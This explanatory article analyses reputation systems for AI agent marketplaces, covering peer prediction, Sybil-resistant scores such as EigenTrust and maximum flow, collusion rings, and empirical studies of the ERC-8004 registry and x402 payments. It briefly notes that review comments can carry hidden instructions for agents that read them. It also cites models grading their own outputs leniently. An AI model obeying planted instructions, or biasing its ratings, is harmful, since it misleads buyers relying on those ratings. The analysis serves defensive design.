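Proof of payment doesn't guarantee that a rating is honest. Resnick and colleagues planted their negative ratings by buying from themselves, and a dishonest seller can plant positive ones the same way. If the marketplace takes a 5% fee on an 80-cent dossier, a seller who buys its own dossier gets 76 cents back and has paid 4 cents for a rating. A rival who wants to leave a bad rating has to pay the full 80 cents, so fake praise is much cheaper than fake criticism. Some agent registries accept ratings without requiring payment at all.

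Sellers have little need to rate buyers. With x402, sellers are paid before they deliver, so they lose almost nothing if only buyers leave feedback. But with escrow, a buyer might refuse good work to get a refund. The marketplace can publish each buyer's refusal rate from the escrow records, which warns sellers without giving them a way to retaliate.

**When to publish.** If the marketplace publishes a complaint immediately, the seller can tell who made it. The marketplace could instead release ratings in shuffled batches of ten, or show only an average. On a blockchain, where everything is public, a buyer can first post a hash of its rating combined with a secret random number, and reveal both later. The hash prevents the buyer from changing the rating and keeps it hidden until then, but the buyer may never reveal it.

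Delaying ratings also leaves buyers unwarned about bad sellers. MercadoLivre kept ratings hidden for up to 21 days, and an agent making one sale a minute could deliver more than 30,000 bad jobs in that time. An agent marketplace needs to limit the delay to minutes or hours for quick services, and should publish ratings early if several buyers complain at once.

**What to ask.** The question "How satisfied were you?" encourages generous answers and means something different to each buyer. Recent work cited in *Engineering cooperation* suggests that ratings are more informative when the questions and scales fit what can go wrong in the market. For a dossier, the buyer could check five random claims and report how many the cited sources support. The marketplace itself can log the delivery time, price and declared software version. Buyers should also be able to correct their feedback later, since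 a made-up figure may be discovered only when somebody relies on it.

Free-text comments can add useful detail, but someone can also hide instructions in them for the next agent that reads them. Buyers' software should choose sellers using only the structured answers and leave the comments for people to read.

A flat payment for each rating gets ratings from customers who would otherwise not leave one, but it also pays people to rate work without checking it. Paying only for good ratings is bribery. Fradkin and Holtz tested a neutral reward on Airbnb by offering guests a coupon to review listings that had no reviews yet, whatever the review said. They got more reviews, and more critical ones, but did not find that guests ended up in better places. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, published by Platform Papers, Fradkin argues that platforms should judge a reputation system by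 the number of transactions and the quality of the matches.

### Paying raters who predict each other

Marketplace operators who want to pay for honest ratings usually can't check which ones are honest. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) addressed this problem with peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report about the same seller.

Suppose 60% of the sellers in a market are careful. A careful seller's dossier passes a buyer's check 90% of the time, and a sloppy seller's passes 20% of the time. If a dossier passes, the chance that its seller is careful rises from 60% to 87%, so the chance that the same seller's next dossier passes the next buyer's check is 81%. If the first dossier fails, the chance that the next one passes is only 31%.

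The marketplace turns each report into a forecast *f* about the next buyer, 0.81 for "good" and 0.31 for "bad". It then pays the first buyer 10 × (1 − (*x* − *f*)²) cents, where *x* is 1 if the second buyer reports "good" and 0 if it reports "bad". This gives the following payments in cents:

| First buyer reports | Second buyer reports "good" | Second buyer reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 9.6 | 3.4 |
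| "Bad" | 5.2 | 9.0 |

Suppose the first buyer got a bad dossier and expects the second to be honest. An honest "bad" earns 0.31 × 5.2 + 0.69 × 9.0, or about 7.9 cents on average. A false "good" earns 0.31 × 9.6 + 0.69 × 3.4, or about 5.4 cents. Lying costs 2.5 cents, and the same is true for a buyer who got a good dossier and reports "bad". Honest reporting is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a rater who lies while everyone else is honest earns less.

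Unfortunately, honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If all raters agree to report "good" whatever they receive, each earns 9.6 cents every time, while honest raters average 8.2 cents. Always reporting "bad" also pays more than honesty, at 9.0 cents. Raters don't need to meet to coordinate, because a rater who can see that everyone else reports "good" does best by reporting the same.

The payments are also small compared with what a seller might offer a rater to lie. A seller can outbid the scheme by offering more than 2.5 cents for a false "good". If the seller offered a full 80-cent refund, the marketplace would have to raise the top payments above $3, about four times the price of the dossier, to keep raters honest. It could recover the money by charging raters a flat fee, but some honest raters would then lose money through bad luck. Bolton and colleagues point out that Miller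 and colleagues did not consider retaliation, which gives raters another reason to lie.

Checking the work costs money too. A buyer who reports "good" without opening the dossier earns 7.3 cents on average if the others are honest, only about a cent less than a buyer who checks. If a check costs two cents in computing, the buyer who skips it comes out ahead. The marketplace also has to know the 60%, 90% and 20% in advance, and these figures change as sellers come and go.

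Peer prediction could still work as a small bonus for raters whom the marketplace picks at random and who don't know each other. It would work better if the marketplace also verified a few jobs itself and penalised raters who rated those jobs incorrectly.

### When the raters are software

Some of the findings about people result from incentives, so they should apply to agents too. An agent like Foreman both buys and sells, so its principal has the same reason as an eBay trader to avoid a fight over ratings. Software may retaliate more consistently than people do, since it can answer each complaint within seconds. Buying reviews also works at least as well when the paid reviewers are programs.

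Missing ratings should be easier to fix. An agent can rate every job without tiring of it, if its principal is willing to pay for checking the work. It can also read every complaint in a seller's history, which eBay's bidders apparently did not do. But an agent that ranks sellers by a single overall score to save computation will make the same mistake.

Leniency is harder to predict. A program has no obvious reason to feel sorry for a seller, but developers train language models to be agreeable, which could also inflate scores. Models can also have biases that people lack. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models can prefer their own writing when they grade, so a seller might get better ratings for using the same model as its customers. A marketplace can test for both problems by giving raters some dossiers with known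 errors, written by different models, and then adjust the raters' scores accordingly.

The number of ratings may also mean less when the buyers are agents. A hundred people who check a dossier will miss different things, so their average rating is fairly reliable, but a hundred agents running the same model may all miss the same invented source. Each agent's rating is honest and comes from a separate paying customer, and peer prediction would pay all of them the top rate for agreeing.

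## Scoring sellers when fake accounts and colluding raters are cheap

A hundred good ratings could come from a hundred customers or from one principal with a hundred accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that a marketplace can't reliably tell these cases apart without a trusted authority, and that tests of an account's resources only limit how many fakes an attacker can run.

### Why nobody can count the people behind the accounts

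In Douceur's model, the only information computers have about each other comes from messages. Two accounts can directly show that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. Suppose a marketplace gives every account one minute to solve a puzzle that takes the weakest honest machine the full minute. An attacker with 1,000 times that machine's computing power can answer for 1,000 accounts. The marketplace also has to test all accounts at the same time, because otherwise even the weakest machine could solve the puzzles in turn and pass for any number of accounts.

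Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has ten accounts can admit as many more as it likes. And if 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, one weak machine can show a different name to each group of ten and get 100 accounts accepted.

A system without an authority would be safe from fake accounts only if participants had nearly identical resources, all accounts were tested at the same time, and each account had to be vouched for by more participants than there are dishonest ones. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that only trusted certification could eliminate the problem, and such certification depends on an authority that gives each party exactly one identity.

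Requiring a locked deposit for each account limits fake accounts better than requiring a computational puzzle, because an attacker can reuse a computer but can't use the same locked dollar to back two accounts at once. A rich attacker can still afford many accounts at $5 each, so the scoring rule also has to limit the influence of any fake raters that get through.

### One small market, scored by hand

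Take a market with two sellers of research dossiers and four honest buyers:

- H is an honest seller. Buyers A, B, C and D have each bought a dossier from H and rated it 4 out of 5.
- S is a cheat. It sent sloppy dossiers to B and C, who rated them 1, and a careful one to D, who rated it 4.
- S's principal also runs five fake buyers, and each of them gives S a 5.

A has never dealt with S and wants to know whether to hire it.

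**Simple averages.** H scores 4 under any kind of average. S's honest ratings average 2.0, and the five fake ratings raise its average to 3.9. Two more fakes would put S ahead of H.

The median is the middle rating, and a trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest. Both work well when fakes are a minority. If S had 30 honest ratings in the same proportions (20 ones and 10 fours), the five fakes would raise the mean from 2.0 to 2.4 and leave the median at 1. But in the small market most of S's ratings are fake, so the median is 5. The trimmed mean is 4.8 if we drop the top and bottom quarter, because that removes the two honest complaints. Both rules rank S above H, which the plain mean did not. This situation is common because new sellers have few ratings.

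**Weights for raters.** A marketplace could give less weight to raters who disagree with everyone else. Suppose it divides each rater's weight by one plus the distance between the rating and the median. S then scores 4.6, because the fakes are the majority and B and C look unreliable. Weighting raters by how much they have spent is no safer if fake buyers can spend money with their own principal and get it back, minus fees.

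**EigenTrust.** Rater weights would be more useful if raters had to earn them from other members. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) proposed a way to do this for file-sharing networks. The algorithm needs participants who both provide and receive services, as many agents do.

Each agent *i* subtracts its unsatisfactory jobs with agent *j* from its satisfactory ones and counts any negative result as zero. It then divides by its total over all agents, which gives a share *c*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The division stops a ring from handing out unlimited trust. The marketplace then repeats this calculation until the scores stop changing:

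new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × (*c*₁ⱼ*t*₁ + *c*₂ⱼ*t*₂ + …) + *a* × *p*ⱼ

Here *t*ⱼ is agent *j*'s score, *p* is a list of pre-trusted agents, such as the network's founders, and the constant *a* sets how much trust returns to them in every round. An agent's score is the share of time a walker would spend at that agent if they followed good ratings from agent to agent but sometimes jumped back to a pre-trusted one.

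In the small market, suppose A is the only pre-trusted agent and *a* is 0.2. A has also had one good job from each of B, C and D, and B, C and H have each had one from A. All the trust starts with A. After one round, A, B, C, D and H have 0.2 each. In the second round, D passes 0.08 to S, because S did one of the two jobs that D was happy with. S sends its trust to the fakes, which send it back.

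The scores settle at 0.41 for A, 0.18 for H, 0.09 for S and 0.08 each for B, C and D. The fakes share the remaining 0.07. Without the jumps back to A, the walker would eventually cross from D to S and never leave, so S and its fakes would end up with all the trust.

H stays well ahead of S, but the fakes lift S above B, C and D. Without them S would score 0.04, less than half as much as any of those three. One fake works as well as five, since S gets the same total back. EigenTrust also discards the complaints from B and C, because it counts a bad experience as zero, the same as no experience.

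Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which up to 70% of peers uploaded only bad files. EigenTrust reduced bad downloads to about 10% of the total when these peers had not coordinated in advance. About 5% of downloads were bad even with no malicious peers, because honest users make mistakes.

**Maximum flow.** A can also score sellers from its own position in the network. Each satisfactory job counts as a pipe from buyer to seller that carries one unit, and a seller's score is the most that can flow to it from A. H scores 4, because one unit arrives directly and one each through B, C and D. S scores 1, because the only route is through D. The fakes can add any number of pipes beyond S, but D's single pipe still limits the flow.

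| Rule | S without fakes | S with five fakes | H with the fakes present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean weighted by agreement | 1.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| EigenTrust | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Maximum flow from A | 1 | 1 | 4 |

### Why a score that is the same for everyone can't be Sybilproof

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score is Sybilproof, or resistant to fake accounts, but that some asymmetric scores are. A score is symmetric if it ignores account labels, so two accounts in identical positions always get the same score. The plain mean and the median are both symmetric.

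"Sybilproof" has two meanings here. A score is value-Sybilproof if none of the attacker's accounts can score higher than the attacker would have scored alone. It is rank-Sybilproof if none of them can catch up with anyone who was ahead of the attacker.

The impossibility holds because S's principal can build a fake copy of the entire market, with its own A, B, C, D and H and the same ratings among them. The fake H has the same record as the real one, so a symmetric rule, which ignores labels, must give both the same score. S's principal then owns an account that scores as high as the best seller. The only symmetric rules that prevent this never rank anyone above anyone else, which makes them useless to a buyer. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture course *Network Economics*, adds that the result holds even if the attacker can create only one extra account.

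The copy doesn't fool A if A does the scoring, because A has bought from the real H and has no connection to the fake one. But starting from one participant doesn't by itself stop a seller from gaining from fake accounts. EigenTrust also starts from A when A is its only pre-trusted agent, and S still gained from one fake account because the walker could go back and forth between S and that account, raising S's score on every visit.

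A score built from separate paths through the network is value-Sybilproof if it meets three conditions. Making a path longer must never increase its value, improving a path must never lower the seller's total, and splitting one path into several must never raise that total. These conditions are sufficient because any path from A to one of S's accounts must enter S's group through a rating from an honest agent. Cutting the path off at that point can't reduce its value, and rejoining paths that the attacker split can't reduce the total. This leaves the score S had without the fake accounts, so none of them can score higher than that.

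Maximum flow meets all three conditions, but sources disagree about whether it is rank-Sybilproof. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) says it is, while Loiseau says it is not. A simple case supports Loiseau if an attacker may also change the ratings it gives. Suppose D has a flow of 3, and a rival receives 3 units through D and 1 from elsewhere, so the rival leads 4 to 3. If D withdraws the good ratings it gave, the rival drops to 1 and D moves ahead without using any fake accounts.

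PathRank avoids this by ranking each seller by its single best path from the buyer. An agent on the best path to a rival is already closer to the buyer than the rival is, so it gains nothing by breaking the path. Loiseau lists PathRank as Sybilproof in both senses. But it ignores useful evidence. From A's position, H has four satisfied customers and B has one, yet PathRank ranks them equally because both are one step away.

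An attack can still be profitable under a value-Sybilproof score. In the small market, each of S's five fakes can also have a flow of 1 from A, because S can vouch for all of them. S could then sell A one sloppy dossier under each of six names. Stannat and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the attacker's accounts, and under maximum flow that total has no limit. One remedy is to let bad work use up trust. If A hires a seller on the strength of D's rating and the work is bad, A can reduce the capacity of its link to D, which lowers the scores of all S's accounts at once.

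### Flow scores on real payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. The research was done at Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC. The system needs no ratings. It follows payment links from a buyer to a seller the buyer already pays, then to another customer of that seller, and then to a new seller that customer also pays.

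Simpler uses of the same data are easy to cheat. If the marketplace counts a seller's customers, the seller can create fake ones. If it counts only customers who share a seller with the buyer, each fake account can qualify by making a tiny payment to a popular seller. Adding up what those customers spend is even worse, since one fake account can pay its own principal $1,000 and get the money back.

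Under maximum flow, a route can add no more to a seller's score than the smallest payment along it. Suppose the buyer has spent $5 with H. A fake customer that pays H one cent and S $1,000 adds only one cent to S's score. To add $5, it has to pay H $5. S's score can't exceed the $5 that the buyer has spent, whatever the attacker does.

Many honest sellers may also reach that ceiling and tie, so Ramji and colleagues tested two looser versions. One adds up the flow through each shared customer separately, as though the buyer's full $5 were available to each of them. For 23.6% of buyers, the most predictive of the three versions ranked the new seller they chose next in first place, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating that version cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for the count of shared customers.

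These results measure whether the system predicts what buyers choose, not whether they were satisfied. With x402, buyers pay before they see the work, so B and C's payments to S would count in S's favour even though both got sloppy dossiers. A marketplace could subtract refunds and complaints, but it would then need reliable feedback again.

The security argument also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any seller the buyer already pays. A cheat could violate this assumption by selling a useful one-cent service to thousands of buyers. Under strict maximum flow, a buyer who has spent one cent on the service is exposed to only one cent of false trust. The version that adds up customers separately loses this limit, because a thousand fake customers of the cheap service would contribute one cent each and pay only transaction fees.

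### What newcomers lose and trusted agents gain

An honest newcomer looks like a fake account that nobody has vouched for yet, so a score that ignores such fakes also ignores honest newcomers. In Anduin, a seller gets no score if there is no route to it from the buyer, and a buyer that has never paid anyone can't score any seller. This disadvantage adds to the dues that newcomers face when pseudonyms are easy to create.

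EigenTrust also starts new peers at zero trust, so Kamvar and colleagues have users download from a zero-trust peer 10% of the time. Fake accounts qualify for these downloads too. If 3 honest newcomers compete with 97 fakes, the honest ones together get 0.3% of all downloads. The 10% rule is still worth having, because always choosing the most trusted peer would eventually send nearly every download request to one peer.

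Pre-trusted agents, by contrast, become very powerful. If A gave S a single good rating in the small market, S's EigenTrust score would rise from 0.09 to 0.21, while H's would fall to 0.12, so S would have good reason to bribe A. Kamvar and colleagues warn that pre-trusted peers must not belong to a malicious group, and suggest keeping their identities secret. That is hard on a blockchain, because anyone who knows *a* and can see all the ratings and scores can run the formula backwards to find out which agents are pre-trusted.

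Scores based on a buyer's own payments don't need an official list, but they favour established sellers in another way. A new seller becomes visible mainly by winning customers who also buy from established sellers. An attacker also has to spend money with established sellers, so those sellers profit from the attack and have little reason to report it.

### Real businesses that trade good ratings

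Sellers can collude without fake accounts. Ten real companies can agree to buy small jobs from one another and leave top ratings. Each is a separate legal entity with its own staff, bank account and satisfied customers. Identity checks and searches for shared funding sources won't reveal the collusion, because the companies have different owners and fund their accounts separately.

Flow scores are vulnerable too, since ring members can pool the trust that each has earned. In the small market, B, C and D each have a flow of 1 from A. If they all rate one another highly, each can receive one unit directly from A and another through each partner, so each score rises to 3. If they also rate S highly, it gets 3 as well. This doesn't contradict Cheng and Friedman's results, which concern a single principal with many accounts, because the trust here comes from three parties that A had good reason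 to rely on.

Kamvar and colleagues describe a more specialised arrangement in which one group of peers provides only good files and uses the trust it earns to promote a second group that provides only bad ones. The first group will pass any audit of its own work. Its only misconduct is giving false ratings, which look the same as D's sincere one.

Two sellers repeatedly rating each other can be a sign of collusion, but A and B do this in the small market and both are honest. Specialist agents may have few possible suppliers, so genuine customers can also form tight groups. A ring can avoid direct exchanges by having B praise C, C praise D, and D praise B. A marketplace that punishes every such pattern will hurt small trades and do little to stop a careful ring.

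It may be more useful to measure how broad a seller's support is. Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, favours notes that people from different groups all find helpful. A marketplace could give extra weight to praise from customers who have little else in common. Ten colluding raters would then count for little more than one customer, but the same would be true of ten honest firms in the same niche.

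*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) takes this further by ranking participants on their weakest signal. Suppose a seller scores 0.9 for ratings, 0.9 for volume and 0.2 for breadth of support. Its average is 0.67, but it is ranked on its minimum, 0.2. Trading more ratings inside a colluding ring raises the first two scores but not the minimum. The ring can improve the seller's rank only if it can cheaply raise the weakest signal.

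Prost designed the system for scientific papers and has not built it. In simulations on synthetic data, fake networks and collusion rings lost rank once their activity rose above a low level. But the ranking also reflected the quality of honest accounts less accurately, because an excellent participant with one weak signal looked bad. The system could also seldom settle criticism for lack of evidence, which would be a serious weakness in a market where sloppy work looks finished.

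### Easy jobs and separate scores

A seller can also build a misleading record out of honest ratings by doing a lot of easy work. An agent that formats a thousand spreadsheets correctly deserves a thousand good ratings, but those ratings are weak evidence that it can find a security flaw.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Every entry records the outcome, the date and how the verifier checked the work. Recent jobs and jobs with stronger checks get more weight, and jobs of other types get none. In the paper's example, automated tests are a stronger check than a scan of the code, and an expert's attempt to break the code is stronger than both.

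In their example, two agents compete to audit a financial program that handles $10 million. The first has done 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and 10 security jobs that only a scanner checked. The second has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, all reviewed by experts. The first agent would probably have the higher overall success rate, but the second has the stronger security card.

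Cards by task type are only useful if the labels are accurate. A cheat can have its fake buyers order trivial jobs and call them security audits, so the strength of the check matters more than the category name. Chishti and colleagues recognise that an agent may also collude with its verifier, and suggest assigning verifiers at random. They leave open how to quantify a check's strength. If one expert review counted the same as ten automated scans, a seller could make up for having no expert review by passing ten scans. For high-risk jobs, it would be safer to set a minimum standard and ignore any check below it.

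Marketplaces might also separate jobs by whether the buyer can undo the result, since a record of drafting good emails doesn't show that an agent knows when to send one. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and recommend stricter controls on actions that can't be reversed.

Chishti and colleagues have designed AgentReputation but have not built or tested it. Splitting an agent's record by type of work makes each success rate less precise, because it rests on fewer jobs. In their example, the first agent has done 500 debugging jobs, so its success rate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The second agent has done only 30 security audits, so its true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 95%. A short record is also easier to fake. Five false ratings would hardly change an overall score based on 500 jobs, but they would make up a seventh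 of a record with 30 genuine ones.

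## Checking whether an existing reputation registry can be relied on

ERC-8004, the registry standard that OKX AI uses, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. All its records are public, so anyone can check whether its ratings are reliable. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They conclude that buyers can't rely on the ratings as they stand.

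### What the standard records and what it leaves out

ERC-8004 defines three registries:

- The **identity registry** gives every agent a number and a token that points to a registration file. The file lists the agent's name, description and web addresses. An owner can register first and add the file later, or never.
- The **reputation registry** stores feedback records. Each has a number, up to two tags describing what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment. Any account can rate any agent, except that the program rejects ratings from the agent's own owner and authorised operators.
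- The **validation registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who reruns the job. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy on the three blockchains.

The standard does not define a reputation score. A built-in function returns a plain average, but whoever calls it must say which raters to count. The standard relies on outside services to work out which raters deserve trust. It also leaves out payments, fixed meanings for the tags, and penalties for dishonest validators.

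An earlier draft from Ethereum Improvement Proposals limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the seller's signed permission for customer feedback. The live version has neither rule. The score limit would have blocked the easiest way to distort the average score. The permission rule was a weaker protection, since a dishonest seller could authorise its own fake customers and refuse the real ones.

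### How many of the agents are real

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. These figures may overstate how many agents offer a working service, because declaring a service doesn't prove that it works.

On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file, and nearly half of the agents came from 446 bulk transactions. Files are more common on BNB Smart Chain, but many are copies. For example, 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain, share a single description of a trading agent. One critic in the discussion thread for the Ethereum Improvement Proposals' standard objected that it is really a registry of service addresses, not of agents, but most entries don't list a service address either.

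Bulk registration isn't necessarily deceptive. An account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

Xiong and colleagues then test whether the ratings are comparable, hard to shift, tied to real jobs, and more expensive to fake than the fraud is worth.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
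| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a job | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost to push a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

### Numbers that can't be averaged

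An average is meaningful only if all the numbers in it measure the same thing. ERC-8004 lets raters use the same field for a score out of 100, a yes or no, a response time or a seller's revenue in dollars. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. A seller with three ratings of 20 out of 100 and one revenue report of $1,600 would have a plain average of 415.

Buyers can filter by tag, but raters don't use the tags consistently. On Ethereum, the 19 records tagged "review" have a median score of 4, yet a quarter of them are 86 or higher. Some raters were apparently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 on the first scale looks like a very low score on the second.

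Agents' scores are also inconsistent across blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the correlation between their scores on the two chains was only 0.05. If the scores measured quality, agents that did well on one chain should tend to do well on the other. Different customers and tags could explain part of the mismatch.

### How few ratings it takes to move an average

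Suppose a seller has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants to move the mean to a target *t* by adding one rating, *v*. The existing ratings add up to *nm*, so the new mean is (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *v* gives:

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. The program accepts values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, so no realistic number of honest ratings would protect the agent.

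If the registry caps ratings at a ceiling *c*, the attacker needs more of them. After *k* ratings at the ceiling, the mean is (*nm* + *kc*)/(*n* + *k*). This reaches the target when *k*(*c* − *t*) is at least *n*(*t* − *m*), so the attacker needs:

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*c* − *t*), rounded up

On a 0–100 scale, a seller with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten fake ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Most sellers have far fewer than ten ratings. Xiong and colleagues examined ratings that seem to use this scale and found that the median agent on each blockchain needs only one top rating to reach 90, and that 68% to 88% of agents need five or fewer.

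Even with a cap, fake criticism has more effect than fake praise. If the lowest rating is zero, an attacker needs *n*(*m* − *t*)/*t* zeros to lower the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to *t*. For a seller with ten ratings, two zeros lower a mean of 90 to below 80, while raising a mean of 80 to 90 takes ten ratings of 100.

Switching to a median wouldn't help much, because a median is reliable only while fake ratings are a minority. Rated agents have just two to seven ratings on average, depending on the blockchain, so a few fakes can be the majority.

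The standard's designers warned against counting every rater. A buyer that counts only raters it trusts is safe from strangers' fake ratings. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the expected services for vetting raters don't exist yet, so each buyer would have to draw up its own list of trusted raters.

### Ratings without jobs

Between 98.7% and 100% of feedback has neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The proofs that do exist are unreliable because the rater writes the file that contains them and the registry doesn't check it.

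Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that raters hadn't mentioned. Only 6.2% of raters on Base had ever sent the kind of signed USDC transfer that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. A payment to anyone counted, so the share who had paid the agent they rated could be lower.

However, the search would miss real customers who paid by card, used another token or rated from a different account. One developer on the discussion thread for the Ethereum Improvement Proposals standard, for example, describes companies that have a regulated custodian sign their payments, so the paying account isn't the agent's own. The search shows that buyers can't confirm most of the ratings, but some of the unconfirmed ones could still be genuine.

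### What a fake rating costs

Raters pay only a network fee, and the median agent needs one top rating to score above 90. The attack therefore typically costs one fee, which ranges from a quarter of a cent on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

Xiong and colleagues compare this with the x402 payments that agents received on Base. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a fake rating. But an attacker can't steal all of an agent's income by changing its score, and the total leaves out payments made through escrow.

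In the dossier example, one sloppy job earns the seller an extra 55 cents, enough to buy about 200 fake ratings on Base. When raters must pay for a job, a fake rating costs 4 cents, so the same money would buy 13.

### Does a shared funder prove that raters are fake?

Between 59% and 91% of raters look like Sybils, but this result depends on a rule about where their money came from.

A new blockchain account normally needs money for network fees before it can rate anyone. Xiong and colleagues find the account that first sent each rater money. If that funder is also a rater, they trace its first funder too. They treat raters who share a source as a suspected group, even if the raters are on different blockchains. They ignore funders that are programs rather than ordinary accounts.

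This rule could flag honest people. Exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from a few ordinary accounts, so two strangers who fund new accounts from the same exchange can have the same first funder. Ignoring programs doesn't fix this, and Xiong and colleagues describe no exception for exchanges. A company that gives its customers a little money for fees would cause the same problem.

Their own payment data give some reason for concern. On Base, the rule flags 713 of the 770 feedback records that declare a proof of payment. But 668 of the 770 refer to real payments into Virtuals' escrow, so at least 611 flagged records are linked to a real payment. Fake customers may have spent real money, or raters may have copied somebody else's payment number. The raters could also be real customers whose accounts had a common funder.

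A shared funder is stronger evidence of common control when the accounts also behave alike. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with one funder left 21,863 ratings on 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback there, and 73% of those ratings were a score of 70. Strangers who used the same exchange would be very unlikely to do that. On Ethereum and Base, the groups that Xiong and colleagues describe in detail include only a small share of raters, so the totals depend more on the funding rule.

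The rule also misses some fakes. On Base, one operator used a program to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more. The main rule does not flag this group because the money came from a program, but Xiong and colleagues found it through a separate check. An attacker could also evade the rule by funding each account from a different exchange. The true share of fakes could therefore be higher or lower than the flagged share.

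Coordinated accounts aren't always trying to cheat. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that one address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings for the first 10,000 agents. Nearly all of its ratings had "liveness" or "trust" tags, which suggests it was an automated service checking whether agents respond. Flagged ratings on BNB Smart Chain also lowered scores by a median of 9 points among agents that had other ratings, so many of them weren't promotion. On Ethereum, they raised scores by a median of 11 points. A buyer should not treat an automated check as a customer review, even if nobody meant to deceive.

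### Is the real activity somewhere else?

Two studies of Ethereum alone also find little activity. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) uses Liu's data on the first 10,000 agents. Only 67 had a service record, 628 had feedback, and 19 had all four of a description file, a service, feedback and a registration on another blockchain. But owners registered all 10,000 within eight hours on launch day, so the sample reflects the initial rush more than later use.

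OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* covers Ethereum until 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had no feedback, and agents rarely rated each other. Xiong and colleagues also found that only about 5% of Ethereum's agents had ratings. On Base, 56% did, though most of those ratings came from flagged accounts.

A reader replied to OB-David that agents may do much of their work off the blockchain, in which case the data would show only the trust that somebody chose to record. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation, especially on Ethereum, where fees are high. This possibility is a good reason not to conclude from the data that agents aren't trading, but it doesn't make the registry more useful to buyers, who can't see unrecorded jobs either.

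The registry has kept growing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 blockchains on 3 August. Base had 79% of the feedback but 10% of the identities. Its count of identities on Base is about 10,000 lower than Xiong and colleagues' count from May, so even simple totals depend on the data source.

### How much of the payment traffic is real

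Requiring proof of payment would help only if the payments came from real customers. Sellers can fake sales through self-dealing, where one wallet is both buyer and seller, or wash trading, where the money eventually returns to the buyer. Several companies have tried to remove such payments from the x402 totals, though most of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) reports that TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing blockchain payments, counted $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers leaves $25.6 million. The last filter probably removes some honest small sellers. Hodge estimates that only 0.6% to 7.5% of the remainder, or $150,000 to $1.9 million, appears to come from agents.

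Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* cites three totals for agent payments over the same 30 days: $24 million in press reports, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after the crypto data firm Artemis applied its own filter for wash trading. Only the drop from $3 million to $1.6 million comes from removing wash trades. Levine is a partner at the crypto investor a16z, which could profit if agent payments grow.

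Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that Artemis flagged an average of 64% of transactions from November 2025 to February 2026. Artemis keeps the details of its method secret to stop cheats from evading it, so outsiders can't check the result.

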